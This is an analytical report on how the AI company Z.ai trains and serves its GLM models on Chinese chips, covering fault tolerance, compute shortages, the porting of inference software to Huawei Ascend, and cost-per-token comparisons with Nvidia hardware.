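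In late 2025 the technical head of an AI startup told Caijing that training on Chinese chips took at least 1.5 times as long as on Nvidia's, including the time to adapt and check the software. He said it also more than doubled the cost of computing, and advised against it unless a company had a special reason. Z.ai has a special reason because it can't count on new Nvidia chips. If the investor commentator 郭 is right that Z.ai had over 150 people preparing to train on Chinese chips in November 2026, the company may be at the stage where most software faults appear.

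### Fault tolerance in GLM-5's reinforcement learning

Z.ai has described how it handles failures in one part of training, the generation of rollouts in reinforcement learning. The servers that generate rollouts work independently, unlike the chips in pretraining, so when one fails the others can continue.

The *GLM-5* report describes the mechanism, which is part of Z.ai's training software, slime:

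1. Each rollout server regularly sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, to the software that manages the rollouts.
2. If the heartbeats show that a server is unhealthy, the software shuts it down and removes it from the router's list. This also applies to servers that still work but have become slow.
3. The router sends retried requests to healthy servers.

Z.ai generated rollouts for GLM-5 on groups of chips, with 64 chips in a group, for example. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a group of that size would fail about once a month. A 10,000-chip cluster would have 156 such groups, and one would fail every five hours, but each failure would remove only 0.6% of the cluster's capacity until the group restarted. In pretraining, the same failure would stop all 10,000 chips.

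For coding tasks, the model writes and runs code in isolated environments called sandboxes, which can also crash and make a good attempt look like a failed one. Z.ai therefore records why each attempt failed and leaves out those that failed because of the sandbox. The software compares a group of attempts at the same task, so if more than half of the group remains, it fills the gaps by repeating valid attempts. Otherwise it drops the whole group. For example, if 20 attempts in a group of 32 were valid, it would fill the other 12 places with repeats, but if only 16 were valid, it would drop the group.

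Heartbeats don't protect the separate chips that update the model. These chips have to work in step, so a failure among them stops the updates. With 2,000 such chips, this would happen about once a day at Meta's failure rate. The rollout servers can keep working during the restart, but Z.ai discards rollouts that began with too old a version of the model, so part of a large backlog could be wasted.

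Z.ai could therefore use less reliable chips for rollouts than for pretraining. If it has a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, this is a reason to use the Chinese ones for rollouts first, as long as their results agree closely enough with those of the training chips.

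## Which GLM services run on Chinese chips?

GLM-5.3-Flash is the only model that Z.ai says it has served to large numbers of users entirely on Chinese chips. The company calls these chips a main resource for inference in general, but it has not published what share of its traffic they handle or said whether any requests go to the 1-gigawatt data center. Serving models would be an easier first use of the data center than pretraining them, although most of the July reports described the site as a place to develop or train models.

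### What Z.ai sells

Z.ai charges other companies per token to use GLM in their software through its API. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan can use GLM up to a quota in coding tools such as Claude Code and Cline. Revenue from the "open platform and API" was 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up from 29 million a year earlier, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. That was 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue. The category includes both coding services and API sales, according to Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*, but Z.ai does not publish the split.

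Z.ai also installs models on customers' own hardware, mainly for large companies and public institutions that want to keep control of their data. These installations brought in 129 million yuan. Some of these customers want GLM to run on Chinese chips, but they supply the chips themselves, so their use of GLM doesn't add to the load on Z.ai's clusters.

Z.ai's free chatbots need its chips, but the interim results include no revenue or traffic figures for them. Other companies can use any chips to serve the GLM models whose parameters Z.ai has published. Z.ai's statements about Chinese chips therefore cover only the requests it handles itself.

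### How fast demand has grown

The platform had 5.8 million registered companies and developers at the end of June and 7.4 million two months later. But many registered users send few requests, so the number of tokens is a better guide to how many chips Z.ai needs. Z.ai has published only growth rates for its total traffic. By 31 August, tokens on the platform had increased more than 40-fold since the start of the year, and Coding Plan tokens more than 23-fold. If the platform's total includes the Coding Plan, the plan's share of tokens fell by roughly 40%, to at most about 60%.

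The only absolute figure is the 62 trillion tokens from the six-day August test of GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha. After five days, the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was more than double DeepSeek's, according to All About Industries (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that OpenRouter offered the model for free, so the test is weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

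Paid use has also grown quickly. Z.ai's managers said its annual recurring revenue, roughly the current month's revenue times twelve, reached $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That was 60% more than in early July. The August figure implies monthly revenue of about $133 million, almost as much as Z.ai's revenue for the first half of the year.

### Shortages of computing power

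Z.ai has repeatedly had too few chips for its subscribers. In January 2026, after GLM-4.7 brought in a surge of users, Z.ai cut new Coding Plan subscriptions to 20% of the usual daily number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) reports that users had been getting slow responses at peak times and errors when they sent too many requests at once.

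In February Z.ai raised the price of its coding plan for new subscribers by at least 30%, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). It also released GLM-5 in stages. Subscribers on Max, the most expensive tier, got full access first, Pro subscribers faced possible limits at peak times, and Lite subscribers had to wait. Z.ai later apologized for the slow rollout and offered refunds, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout*.

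In June, Z.ai rationed use of GLM-5.2 by time of day. The model used up a subscriber's quota at three times the standard rate in peak hours and twice the standard rate at other times, according to *Zhipu AI Releases GLM-5.2 with 1M Token Context Window* (2026). GLM-5.2 also accepts up to 1 million tokens at once, up from 200,000, so the largest requests can need about five times as much cache memory.

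Z.ai also attributes the price rises to better models, so they aren't clear evidence of a shortage. The limit on new subscriptions is stronger evidence, because it meant turning away paying customers. Other Chinese developers had the same problem. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers in July, two days after releasing its Kimi K3 model, to keep enough computing power for existing ones, according to 凤凰网科技.

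Z.ai's computing shortage seems to have eased once it activated more Chinese chips and reopened Coding Plan sales in the summer. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) reports that in September Z.ai raised its year-end target for annual recurring revenue by 25%, to $3 billion, after new funding eased the computing bottleneck.

### What Z.ai has said about its chips

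In its February press release for GLM-5, Z.ai named Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin chips for inference, according to a news-agency report on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Z.ai may have been answering customers' requests on all four makes, or it may only have meant that the model could run on them.

The claim about GLM-5.3-Flash is clearer. According to a Caixin headline, all inference during the Ox Alpha test ran on Chinese chips. Z.ai had not done this before, so its other busy services must have run at least partly on foreign chips until then. Users can't tell which chips process their requests, so they still have to trust Z.ai's claim.

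The test was also a cautious way to try out a new cluster. If the service had failed, Z.ai would have had no subscribers to refund, and few people would have known that the model was its own.

The table sets out what is public about each service.

| Service | Chips that answer the requests |
|---|---|
| API, GLM-5.3-Flash | Chinese chips only, according to Z.ai |
| API, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 | Undisclosed; both models can run on several Chinese makes |
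| API, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 | Undisclosed |
| Coding Plan | Undisclosed; probably Chinese chips in part |
| Chatbots | Undisclosed |
| Installations at customers' sites | The customer's own, Chinese or foreign |

The evidence that the Coding Plan runs on Chinese chips is indirect. In its interim results, Z.ai compares the cost of Chinese chips and imported GPUs "in coding scenarios", so it has at least measured coding work on Chinese chips. The plan also went back on sale around when the new chips came into use, but Z.ai could have moved other services to those chips and freed Nvidia chips for the plan.

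### How much of the traffic runs on them

If Chinese chips are a main resource for inference, they could be handling anywhere from a third of Z.ai's traffic to nearly all of it. Z.ai's revenue allows a very rough estimate of their share during the week of the test. At $1.6 billion a year, Z.ai earned about $4.4 million a day. Assuming customers paid an average of $0.20 to $1 per million tokens, they used 4 to 22 trillion tokens a day. The free test added about 10 trillion a day, all on Chinese chips, so the test alone would have made up roughly a third to 70% of Z.ai's tokens that week.

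The model's share of computing was probably smaller, because it needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as GLM-5. Its share of revenue must have been smaller still, because the test was free and Z.ai now sells the model at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. But some of the paid traffic for other models probably also ran on Chinese chips.

The results call on 31 August did not establish which GLM services run on Chinese chips. Published accounts of it, such as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), do not break down Z.ai's computing by chip maker or mention the new data center.

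### Why the new site might serve users first

An operator can start serving a model once a few dozen chips are installed and connected, which is enough to hold one copy, and can add copies as more chips arrive. A large pretraining run can't begin until thousands of chips are working on one fast network. A site that was only partly operating in July would therefore have been more useful for serving than for pretraining.

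A chip failure also does less damage in serving than in pretraining, where it would stop the whole run. As with rollouts, a failed chip takes out only its own group. If Z.ai served users with 100,000 chips in groups of 64, one group would be 0.06% of the capacity, and the affected users would have to wait for another group to process their requests again.

Immature software is also less of a problem in serving than in training. Serving needs no kernels for computing gradients, and the groups of chips don't all have to be the same make. Z.ai can send a small share of requests to a new cluster, compare the answers with those from its existing chips, and switch back if something is wrong. A calculation error during serving usually spoils one answer, whereas an error during training can affect the parameters and every answer the model gives afterwards.

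Z.ai also had a commercial reason to start with serving, because it was turning away subscribers. Chang wrote in July that the data center and the purchase of the software company XCore Sigma would ease Z.ai's shortage of computing power and make inference more efficient.

### The case for training

Most of the July reports nevertheless put training or development first. The URL of Bloomberg's article, which ServerNews links to, contains "with Chinese chips to train AI", which was probably part of the headline. Bloomberg's source seems to have spoken less specifically of developing GLM, which could include generating rollouts and testing models as well as pretraining.

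The size of the site also suggests that Z.ai uses it for training. Z.ai could serve users from many smaller data centers, but the chips in a pretraining run work best close together. This is weak evidence, because a large site can also be cheaper to build and power than several small ones.

Z.ai's spending is better evidence that it needs a lot of computing for training. In the first half of 2026, its cloud services cost 622 million yuan to run, based on the revenue and gross profit in its interim results. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development. Pay for the whole company was 482 million, so at least 1.65 billion of the research spending went on other things. Most of that was probably computing, which would mean Z.ai used more computing for training and experiments than for serving customers.

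The balance has probably shifted since then. Running the cloud services cost about 21 times as much as a year earlier, while research spending had grown by only a third. By August, Z.ai's monthly revenue was more than five times its average for the first half of the year.

For now, the Chinese chips at the site are probably used mainly for serving. Z.ai has described large-scale inference on such chips, but its last confirmed training run on them was for the much smaller GLM-Image. Pretraining could become the main use later if Z.ai gets its training software working on enough of them.

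### Switching between customers and rollouts

The same chips could serve customers and help with training, because generating rollouts for reinforcement learning is also inference. Switching a group of chips from one job to the other mostly means loading a different version of the model. GLM-5 takes about 744 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so each chip in a group of 64 would load only about 12 gigabytes.

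According to Z.ai's interim results, its training system, slime, handles training and large-scale rollouts in a "common data flow", and the company can apply settings and scheduling methods from reinforcement learning directly to the services it runs for customers. Z.ai does not say there whether it moves chips between training and serving.

Demand that varies over the day would be a good reason to use the serving chips for rollouts too. Z.ai deducted less from users' quotas for GLM-5.2 outside peak hours, and until the end of September it cut the off-peak rate further, to the standard rate. A company would have little reason to encourage off-peak use unless it had idle chips. Z.ai could generate rollouts on those chips instead, then use them to serve customers again when traffic picked up. Rollouts that took many hours would have to pause or move to other chips.

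Unlike answers to customers, rollouts also have to agree closely with the results of the chips that update the model. Z.ai could therefore waste many rollouts if it generates them on Chinese chips that are good enough for customers but updates the model on Nvidia chips. If Z.ai keeps that waste low, the new data center could help train GLM models even if every parameter update happens elsewhere.

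## How was the software for serving GLM models moved off CUDA?

Z.ai kept the upper layers of the software, which are open source and mostly independent of the chip, and reworked the lower layers. For Huawei's Ascend chips, it compressed the model, wrote new attention kernels, and adapted two inference engines, vLLM-Ascend and SGLang. Public code and guides show that GLM-5 and its successors run on Ascend, though some features came late or with restrictions. Z.ai lists six other makes of Chinese chip but has published almost nothing about how it adapted the model to them.

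The *GLM-5* report covers the Ascend work in about a page. An example request, with 100,000 tokens of code and instructions from a coding agent, shows where each change matters.

### Fitting the model on one machine

Z.ai aimed to run GLM-5 on one Atlas 800T A3, a Huawei server with eight Ascend 910C chips. Each 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so the server has 1,024 gigabytes. GLM-5 needs about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than the server can hold.

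Z.ai therefore used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Huawei's msModelSlim tool reduced the weights in the attention and ordinary layers to 8-bit integers and those in the experts, which hold most of the parameters, to 4-bit integers. This format is called W4A8 because most weights use 4 bits and the activations, or intermediate results, use 8. GLM-5.2, a later model with the same number of parameters, takes up 377 gigabytes in this format and 774 with 8-bit weights, according to SGLang's deployment guide.

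A 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, so a few unusually large numbers can make the others in their group much less accurate. Suppose a group contains 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 7. A scale that reaches 7 has steps of about 1, so the other three numbers all round to 0. Steps small enough to tell those three apart would make the scale end long before 7. Z.ai used a method called QuaRot, which mixes the numbers so that a large one is spread over many others, then reverses the mixing elsewhere in the calculation. Apart from rounding, the result stays the same. A second method, Flex_AWQ_SSZ, calibrates the scales.

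Z.ai also rounded the model's parameters to 4 bits during fine-tuning so that the model learned to work with rounded values. The company reports no significant loss of accuracy from the compression on Ascend but doesn't give benchmark scores for the compressed model.

vLLM-Ascend's public guide *GLM-5/GLM-5.1* confirms that the model fits on one machine. (vLLM-Ascend is the version of the open-source engine vLLM for Huawei's chips.) The guide's settings, which are limits set by the operator rather than measured capacities, also show how much the format matters.

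| Weights | Machines | Total memory | Longest request | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit experts | One Atlas 800 A2 | 512 GB | 32,768 tokens | 2 |
| 4-bit experts | One Atlas 800 A3 | 1,024 GB | 200,000 tokens | 8 |
| 8-bit | One Atlas 800 A3 | 1,024 GB | 40,960 tokens | 8 |
| 8-bit | Two Atlas 800 A3 | 2,048 GB | 200,000 tokens | 32 |
| 16-bit | Two Atlas 800 A3 | 2,048 GB | 8,192 tokens | 32 |

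One A3 machine probably can't handle eight requests of 200,000 tokens at once. In the single-machine setup, all 16 processors work on every request, and each must hold a full copy of the request's cache. At 16 bits, the cache takes roughly 110 kilobytes per token, which is about 11 gigabytes for the 100,000-token example and 22 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens. The compressed model fills about 24 of each processor's 64 gigabytes of memory, so only one 200,000-token request fits comfortably.

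### New kernels for attention

The engine processes the prompt in pieces. With vLLM-Ascend's setting of 4,096 tokens per piece, the example prompt takes 25 passes through the model. Attention was the hardest part of each pass to move to Ascend, because GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens and then ignores the rest.

The indexer makes this choice. It keeps a short list of numbers, called a key, for every earlier token, and produces several queries for the current one. It then scores each earlier token:

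score = sum over all queries of (query's weight × the larger of 0 and query · key)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The indexer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of the example prompt, that is 2% of the earlier tokens, but the indexer still has to score all 100,000 of them in every layer.

Choosing the tokens can take more memory traffic than the attention itself. *IndexServe* (2026), a paper from Peking University and Huawei, reports that in DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses the same method, each earlier token takes up 256 bytes per layer in the index and 1,152 in the main cache. If GLM-5 uses the same formats, it reads about 26 megabytes per layer to choose the tokens and 2.4 megabytes to attend to them. Ordinary attention would read 115 megabytes.

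The steps also suit different parts of an Ascend chip. Its matrix unit multiplies queries and keys, while its vector unit handles the comparison with 0, the weights and the selection. If each step is a separate kernel, the chip writes 100,000 scores to memory after one step and reads them back for the next. Z.ai wrote three fused kernels to avoid this kind of waste:

- **Lightning Indexer** calculates the scores and selects the top tokens in one kernel, so the chip can compute some scores while it fetches the keys for others.
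- **Sparse Flash Attention** fetches the selected tokens, which are scattered through memory, and computes attention over them in parallel.
- **MLAPO** combines 13 small operations that prepare each token for attention, and uses the matrix and vector units at the same time.

MLAPO matters most when the model is generating its answer, because each operation then involves little computation and starting it takes a large share of the time. With about 80 layers and 13 operations per layer, the model needs more than 1,000 starts per token. If each start took 5 microseconds, they would add about 5 milliseconds to every token. MLAPO reduces the number of starts to about 80 per token.

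Z.ai did not publish these kernels' speeds or how much each contributed, but work on a related model suggests that the approach is sound. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that most of the gain from tuning sparse attention for training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C came from moving less data to and from memory, not from faster arithmetic.

### Why Z.ai changed the attention heads

Once the prompt is in the cache, the model produces its answer token by token. GLM-5 saves memory by storing a compressed summary of 576 numbers for each token in each layer, which all attention heads share. Z.ai also tested an uncompressed alternative with eight groups of heads, which stores 2,048 numbers, 3.6 times as many.

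The compression makes decode require more computation. Each head compares the new token directly with the 576-number summaries, instead of the 128 numbers it would otherwise use, so each comparison takes 4.5 times as much arithmetic.

How much this matters depends on the chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each performs about 2,200 operations for every 1,152-byte summary it reads. Together, they perform roughly 280,000 operations per summary, or 240 per byte. An Nvidia H800 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so the arithmetic and the reading take nearly the same time, and neither part of the chip is idle for long.

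On a chip that can do less arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory, computing speed would limit a model with 128 attention heads, leaving some memory bandwidth unused. The *GLM-5* report describes DeepSeek's choice of 128 heads as inappropriate for "other hardware" but doesn't name any. At its theoretical peak, the Ascend 910C has almost exactly the right balance, at about 244 operations per byte, though this leaves no margin for a kernel that runs below peak speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing power designed for China, is a far worse match, at only about 37. Z.ai may therefore have had the H20 in mind as much as any Chinese chip.

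Z.ai cut the number of attention heads by a third and enlarged each one from 192 numbers to 256. During decode, each head works with the same 576 numbers whatever its own size, so having a third fewer heads means a third less arithmetic. In Z.ai's tests on four benchmarks, the new design scored about the same as the old one.

Z.ai had to make this change before pretraining because it is part of the model itself, whereas kernels and number formats can change after a model is finished.

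### Several tokens per pass

GLM-5 can also produce more than one token each time the chip reads its parameters. In multi-token prediction (MTP), a small extra layer drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects.

In Z.ai's tests on its own private prompts, GLM-5 gained an average of 2.76 tokens per pass when the extra layer drafted four tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Z.ai attributes the improvement to training three prediction steps that share one set of parameters, whereas DeepSeek trained only one step and reused it. On its code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai reports a further increase of up to 20% for GLM-5.2.

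MTP requires extra arithmetic because the chip checks some drafts that it then throws away. This adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, as they usually are in decode with few requests. But MTP also complicates the software, since the engine has to coordinate the draft layer, the full model and the cache.

### Changes to the inference engines

Z.ai's changes to vLLM-Ascend and SGLang mainly keep the chips from sitting idle. After each decode step, the chosen token is copied to the server's CPU, which prepares the next step. In vLLM, Z.ai made the copying and the preparation run at the same time.

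Both engines can also reuse earlier results when a coding agent resends the same text. SGLang's RadixCache does this for requests with the same beginning. Another feature moves part of the cache to the server's main memory, which is slower but much larger.

Z.ai also changed how the chips share the work, so that each group of processors computes attention for different requests while the experts are spread over all the processors. This reduces the number of copies of each cache but requires more data exchanges for the experts. A technique called FlashComm breaks up the exchanges in which chips add together their partial results, so that these exchanges overlap with computation.

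Z.ai ran prefill and decode on separate hardware during reinforcement learning, but the *GLM-5* report doesn't mention this among the Ascend changes. vLLM-Ascend's guide includes a full example of the separation with six A3 machines:

1. Two machines read prompts in pieces of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. They send the finished cache over the network to one of the other four machines. For the example request, that is about 11 gigabytes at 16 bits.
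3. The four machines run 16 decode engines on four processors each, and every engine handles up to eight requests. With three MTP drafts for each new token, an engine processes at most 32 tokens per step.

The six machines can therefore generate up to 128 answers at once. Each cache needs four copies instead of 16, so long requests take up much less of the total memory.

The prefill and decode machines also use different software. In decode, the engine records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it, which saves the time of starting them one by one. In the prefill example, the engine starts kernels individually, because the time this takes matters less when each kernel processes thousands of tokens.

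### What Z.ai's performance claim leaves out

Z.ai concludes that GLM-5 on one Chinese machine performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and costs 50% less to deploy for long sequences. The report gives no speeds, prompt lengths or numbers of users, and both comparisons are ambiguous.

"Dual-GPU" probably means two servers. It can hardly mean two chips, because two Nvidia H200s have 282 gigabytes of memory, which is too little even for the 4-bit version. With newer Nvidia hardware, though, one server is enough. According to vLLM's recipe for GLM-5.2, a single server with eight H200s can run the model with 8-bit weights.

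The baseline may have been two older Nvidia servers, since the 8-bit model would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte H800s. If Z.ai compared two such servers with one Ascend machine running 4-bit experts, part of the advantage came from the compression, which can also be used on Nvidia chips.

The 50% saving has no stated baseline either. Elsewhere in the report, Z.ai writes that sparse attention lets it handle 128,000-token texts at half the GPU cost. If this is the same saving, it comes from the model's design and applies to Nvidia chips too.

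### What works in the public software

vLLM-Ascend first supported GLM-5 in version 0.17.0rc1, a release candidate. Z.ai's *GLM-5* readme also lists the SGLang and xLLM engines for Ascend.

Release-day support for a new model can be provisional. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, the Ascend code for SGLang was ready but not yet part of the main program, so SGLang directed users to daily test builds. In July, the 8-bit weights that SGLang recommended lacked MTP, and vLLM-Ascend marked its 4-bit version for a single A3 machine as experimental.

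By November, support was broader. vLLM-Ascend's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.3* lists both models as officially supported in version 0.30.0, with MTP. But for A3 machines it offers only 8-bit weights, and with those a single machine can process at most 32,768 tokens per request. The 100,000-token example would need two machines. SGLang offers 4-bit experts for GLM-5.2. According to SGLang, its tuned setup uses 32 cards, or four machines.

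| Feature in Z.ai's report | GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 on Ascend | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit experts | Available, up to 200,000 tokens on one A3 machine | GLM-5.2 in SGLang; vLLM-Ascend's November guide lists only 8-bit weights for A3 |
| MLAPO kernel | Switched on in the 8-bit examples, not in the 4-bit ones | Switched on in the two-machine example |
| MTP | Three drafts | Three drafts on A3; missing from some weights in July |
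| Separate prefill and decode | Full example with six machines | Example for demonstration only |

The last row matters for a commercial service because the vLLM-Ascend project doesn't recommend its GLM-5.2 example for production and advises operators to add MindIE Motor, a separate program. So the public code doesn't include everything a company like Z.ai would run. Z.ai may also have better versions it hasn't published.

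SGLang's tuned examples for GLM-5.1 run at practical speeds. SGLang reports that they produce a token every 20 to 50 milliseconds on 16 to 48 cards, with 4-bit experts. The examples with prompts of 16,000 tokens or more all run prefill and decode separately.

On Nvidia chips, engineers could start with more of the software already in place. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia B300s. vLLM already had mature support for the model's experts, sparse attention and MTP, so the engineers could concentrate on combining and tuning them.

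### A difficult port of a similar model

A new user of Ascend may have far more trouble than the guides suggest. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one for text only and one that also handles images, on 16 Ascend 910 processors. Like GLM-5, both versions use a mixture of experts and DeepSeek's sparse attention.

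Getting them to work took twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend. Some bugs caused crashes, but others were harder to notice. When Yu split the layers of the image version into two groups, the software at the boundary merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate. The model kept running, but its output was wrong. In other cases the program started normally and failed only when the first real request arrived.

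Yu also had to switch off features that should have made the models faster. FlashComm and a fused kernel for the experts didn't work with images, and the safest setup for text left out MTP because it was unstable. Under sustained load, kernels sometimes read invalid memory addresses, which stopped the service. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text service worked best with about four streams of requests at once, and its total output fell when Yu added more.

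Not all of these problems apply to GLM-5. Yu used version 0.13 of vLLM-Ascend, which predates GLM-5 support, and many of the patches concerned images or the split into two groups of layers. The GLM-5 guide switches on FlashComm, MTP and, in some examples, the fused expert kernel. But Yu found that features that work separately can fail in combination, so a list of supported features doesn't show that they work together. After the fixes, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks, so the chips could produce correct results.

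### The indexer's memory problem

Even with working kernels, GLM-5's index can limit how many users a machine serves. Engines can move most of the main cache to the server's ordinary memory and fetch only the 2,048 selected tokens. They can't do this efficiently with the index, because the indexer scans all of it for every new token. With long requests, the indexes fill the chip's memory before its arithmetic units are fully used.

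*IndexServe* moves the indexes to separate chips that several decode engines share. Scoring earlier tokens requires none of the model's parameters, so these chips can use nearly all their memory for indexes. For DeepSeek-V3.2, each request exchanges about 16 kilobytes per layer with them, regardless of the text's length.

The system was tested on Ascend A3 machines with GLM-5.1, using 4-bit weights and texts of about 40,000 to 140,000 tokens. After accounting for the extra chips, it produced 2.5 to 2.9 times as many tokens per second as a system that kept the indexes on the decode chips. These figures compare maximum output, when users can accept slower answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit was small when each token had to arrive within 80 milliseconds.

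The first version also shows that speed depends heavily on low-level software. On its own, moving DeepSeek's indexes to other chips reduced output from 62 to 45 tokens per second, because the server's CPU had to start every data exchange. Output rose to 346 tokens per second after the researchers let the chips exchange data directly and improved the memory management and batching. The design also needs very fast links between machines, which the A3 system has but systems built on other Chinese chips may not.

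Z.ai reduced the problem in GLM-5.2 by changing the model again so that each group of four neighboring layers shares one indexer. Z.ai calls this IndexShare and reports that it requires 2.9 times fewer operations per token when the text is 1 million tokens long. The index should also shrink to about a quarter of its size if only one layer in four has to store keys. But the engines for every make of chip then had to support the new design.

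### Seven makes of chip

Z.ai gives a worked example for only one of GLM-5's seven platforms, Ascend. For the other six (Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame), Z.ai doesn't name the engines, kernels or number formats, or say whether one machine can hold the model. "Adapted" could mean anything from a successful test to a finished service.

If each make of chip needed its own version of the three fused kernels, Z.ai and its partners would have to write and test 21 kernels. A new model design can require them to repeat that work.

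New chips from the same company can need different software too. vLLM-Ascend's guide uses 8-bit integers for the A3, but 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats for Huawei's newer 950DT. It warns users not to swap the two sets of weights. A single eight-chip 950DT server can hold GLM-5.3 in the 4-bit format, though the guide reports testing only startup and short requests in this setup.

A compiler can reduce the work. Programmers describe a kernel once in a language such as Triton, and a compiler for each chip decides how to divide the computation and when to move data. If a model needs 30 special kernels on seven makes of chip, programmers would have to write 210 kernels by hand. Compilers reduce that to 30 kernels and seven compilers, and the compilers can be reused for the next model.

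But compiled kernels are often slower than the best handwritten ones, especially for operations like the indexer's selection or fetching scattered tokens. SGLang therefore needs both kinds on Ascend, and it lists Triton-Ascend and a separate library of kernels for Huawei's chips as required software.

Z.ai combined small operations by hand with MLAPO, but compilers can also do this automatically. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch's compiler does it while a program runs. Yu found that vLLM-Ascend didn't support this, so operations that nobody had combined in advance ran one at a time.

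### XCore Sigma

Z.ai gained a team that specializes in this problem by buying XCore Sigma (中科加禾). The purchase became public in July 2026. XCore Sigma came out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, according to Securities Times (证券时报).

Its compiler, runtime system and inference engine handle most of the steps needed to run a model on a chip. The runtime system manages memory and starts the kernels while the model runs.

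证券时报 reported that analysts expect Z.ai to use its chips more fully, spend less on inference and get new models running sooner, but the basis for this expectation is weak. 钛媒体 published nearly the same sentences on the same morning and attributed them to people familiar with the matter. Neither report names a chip that XCore Sigma's software supports or gives a speed for any GLM model.

The purchase also came too late to help with GLM-5, which Z.ai had adapted to all seven platforms by February. It could help more with later designs such as GLM-5.4, whose repeated layers need support on every chip that serves the model. It would probably help most on chips other than Ascend, because Huawei has many engineers working on kernels and engines for its own chips, while smaller chip companies have fewer people available for each new GLM model.

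## Does serving on Chinese chips cost as little as on Nvidia's?

Serving on Chinese chips may cost as little as on Nvidia's, depending on the Nvidia chip, but Z.ai has not published enough for anyone to check. In its interim results of 31 August 2026, the company reported that its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, and that Chinese chips now cost about the same per token as imported ones in coding. Prices and speeds reported in the trade press suggest that Huawei's newer chips can match Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, on cost per token. To match the much newer GB300, a Huawei chip would have to cost about a third as much per hour.

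### What Z.ai claims

In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Z.ai mentions its 100,000 Chinese chips and then reports "unit Token inference costs declining by 80% from the beginning of the year". Later, in a separate passage on GLM-5.3-Flash, it writes that the cost per token on Chinese chips is "comparable in cost-performance to mainstream imported GPUs" in coding.

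| | 80% fall | Parity with imported chips |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Z.ai's own cost at the start of 2026 | "Mainstream imported GPUs", not named |
| Chinese chip | Not named | Not named |
| Model | Not stated | Probably GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Type of work | Not stated | Coding |
| Period | Start of the year to August | Not stated |
| Costs included | Not stated | Not stated |

US rules keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, so "mainstream" most likely means older or slower models such as the H20, H800 or H200. In March, Z.ai made the bolder claim that inference on Chinese chips was comparable in efficiency to "top-tier global chips", according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

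The costs probably include power and networking, because Z.ai mostly rents its computing and rental fees normally cover both, along with wear on the chips. The salaries of engineers who write kernels probably count as research spending instead.

On the day Z.ai published the results, its board secretary, Xiao Lei, was more cautious. Yicai Global reported that he told investors the main question was now how to verify that Chinese chips are economical, rather than whether they work.

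### How to calculate the cost of a token

The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = cost of one chip for an hour ÷ millions of tokens it produces in that hour

A chip's hourly cost includes its purchase price, spread over its working life, and its share of the power, network, building and staff. A chip that runs half as fast as another does the same work for the same total cost if its hourly cost is half as much.

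BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown*, a repost from a Chinese trade blog, gives purchase prices and yearly costs for three clusters that each handle 10,000 requests per second. Dividing the yearly costs by the number of chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives the hourly costs per chip below. BestHub puts the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950PR at 50% to 60% of the H100's, and the cluster sizes imply about 67% for the 910C. The example assumes that an H100 produces 1,000 tokens per second. A different speed would change all three costs in the same proportion.

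| Chip | Purchase price | Cost per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $35,000 | $3.50 | 1,000 | $0.97 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $24,900 | $2.00 | 667 | $0.83 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $13,700 | $1.21 | 550 | $0.61 |

The 950PR is much slower than the H100, but its tokens cost 37% less to produce. The two chips would cost the same per token if the 950PR ran at about 34% of the H100's speed.

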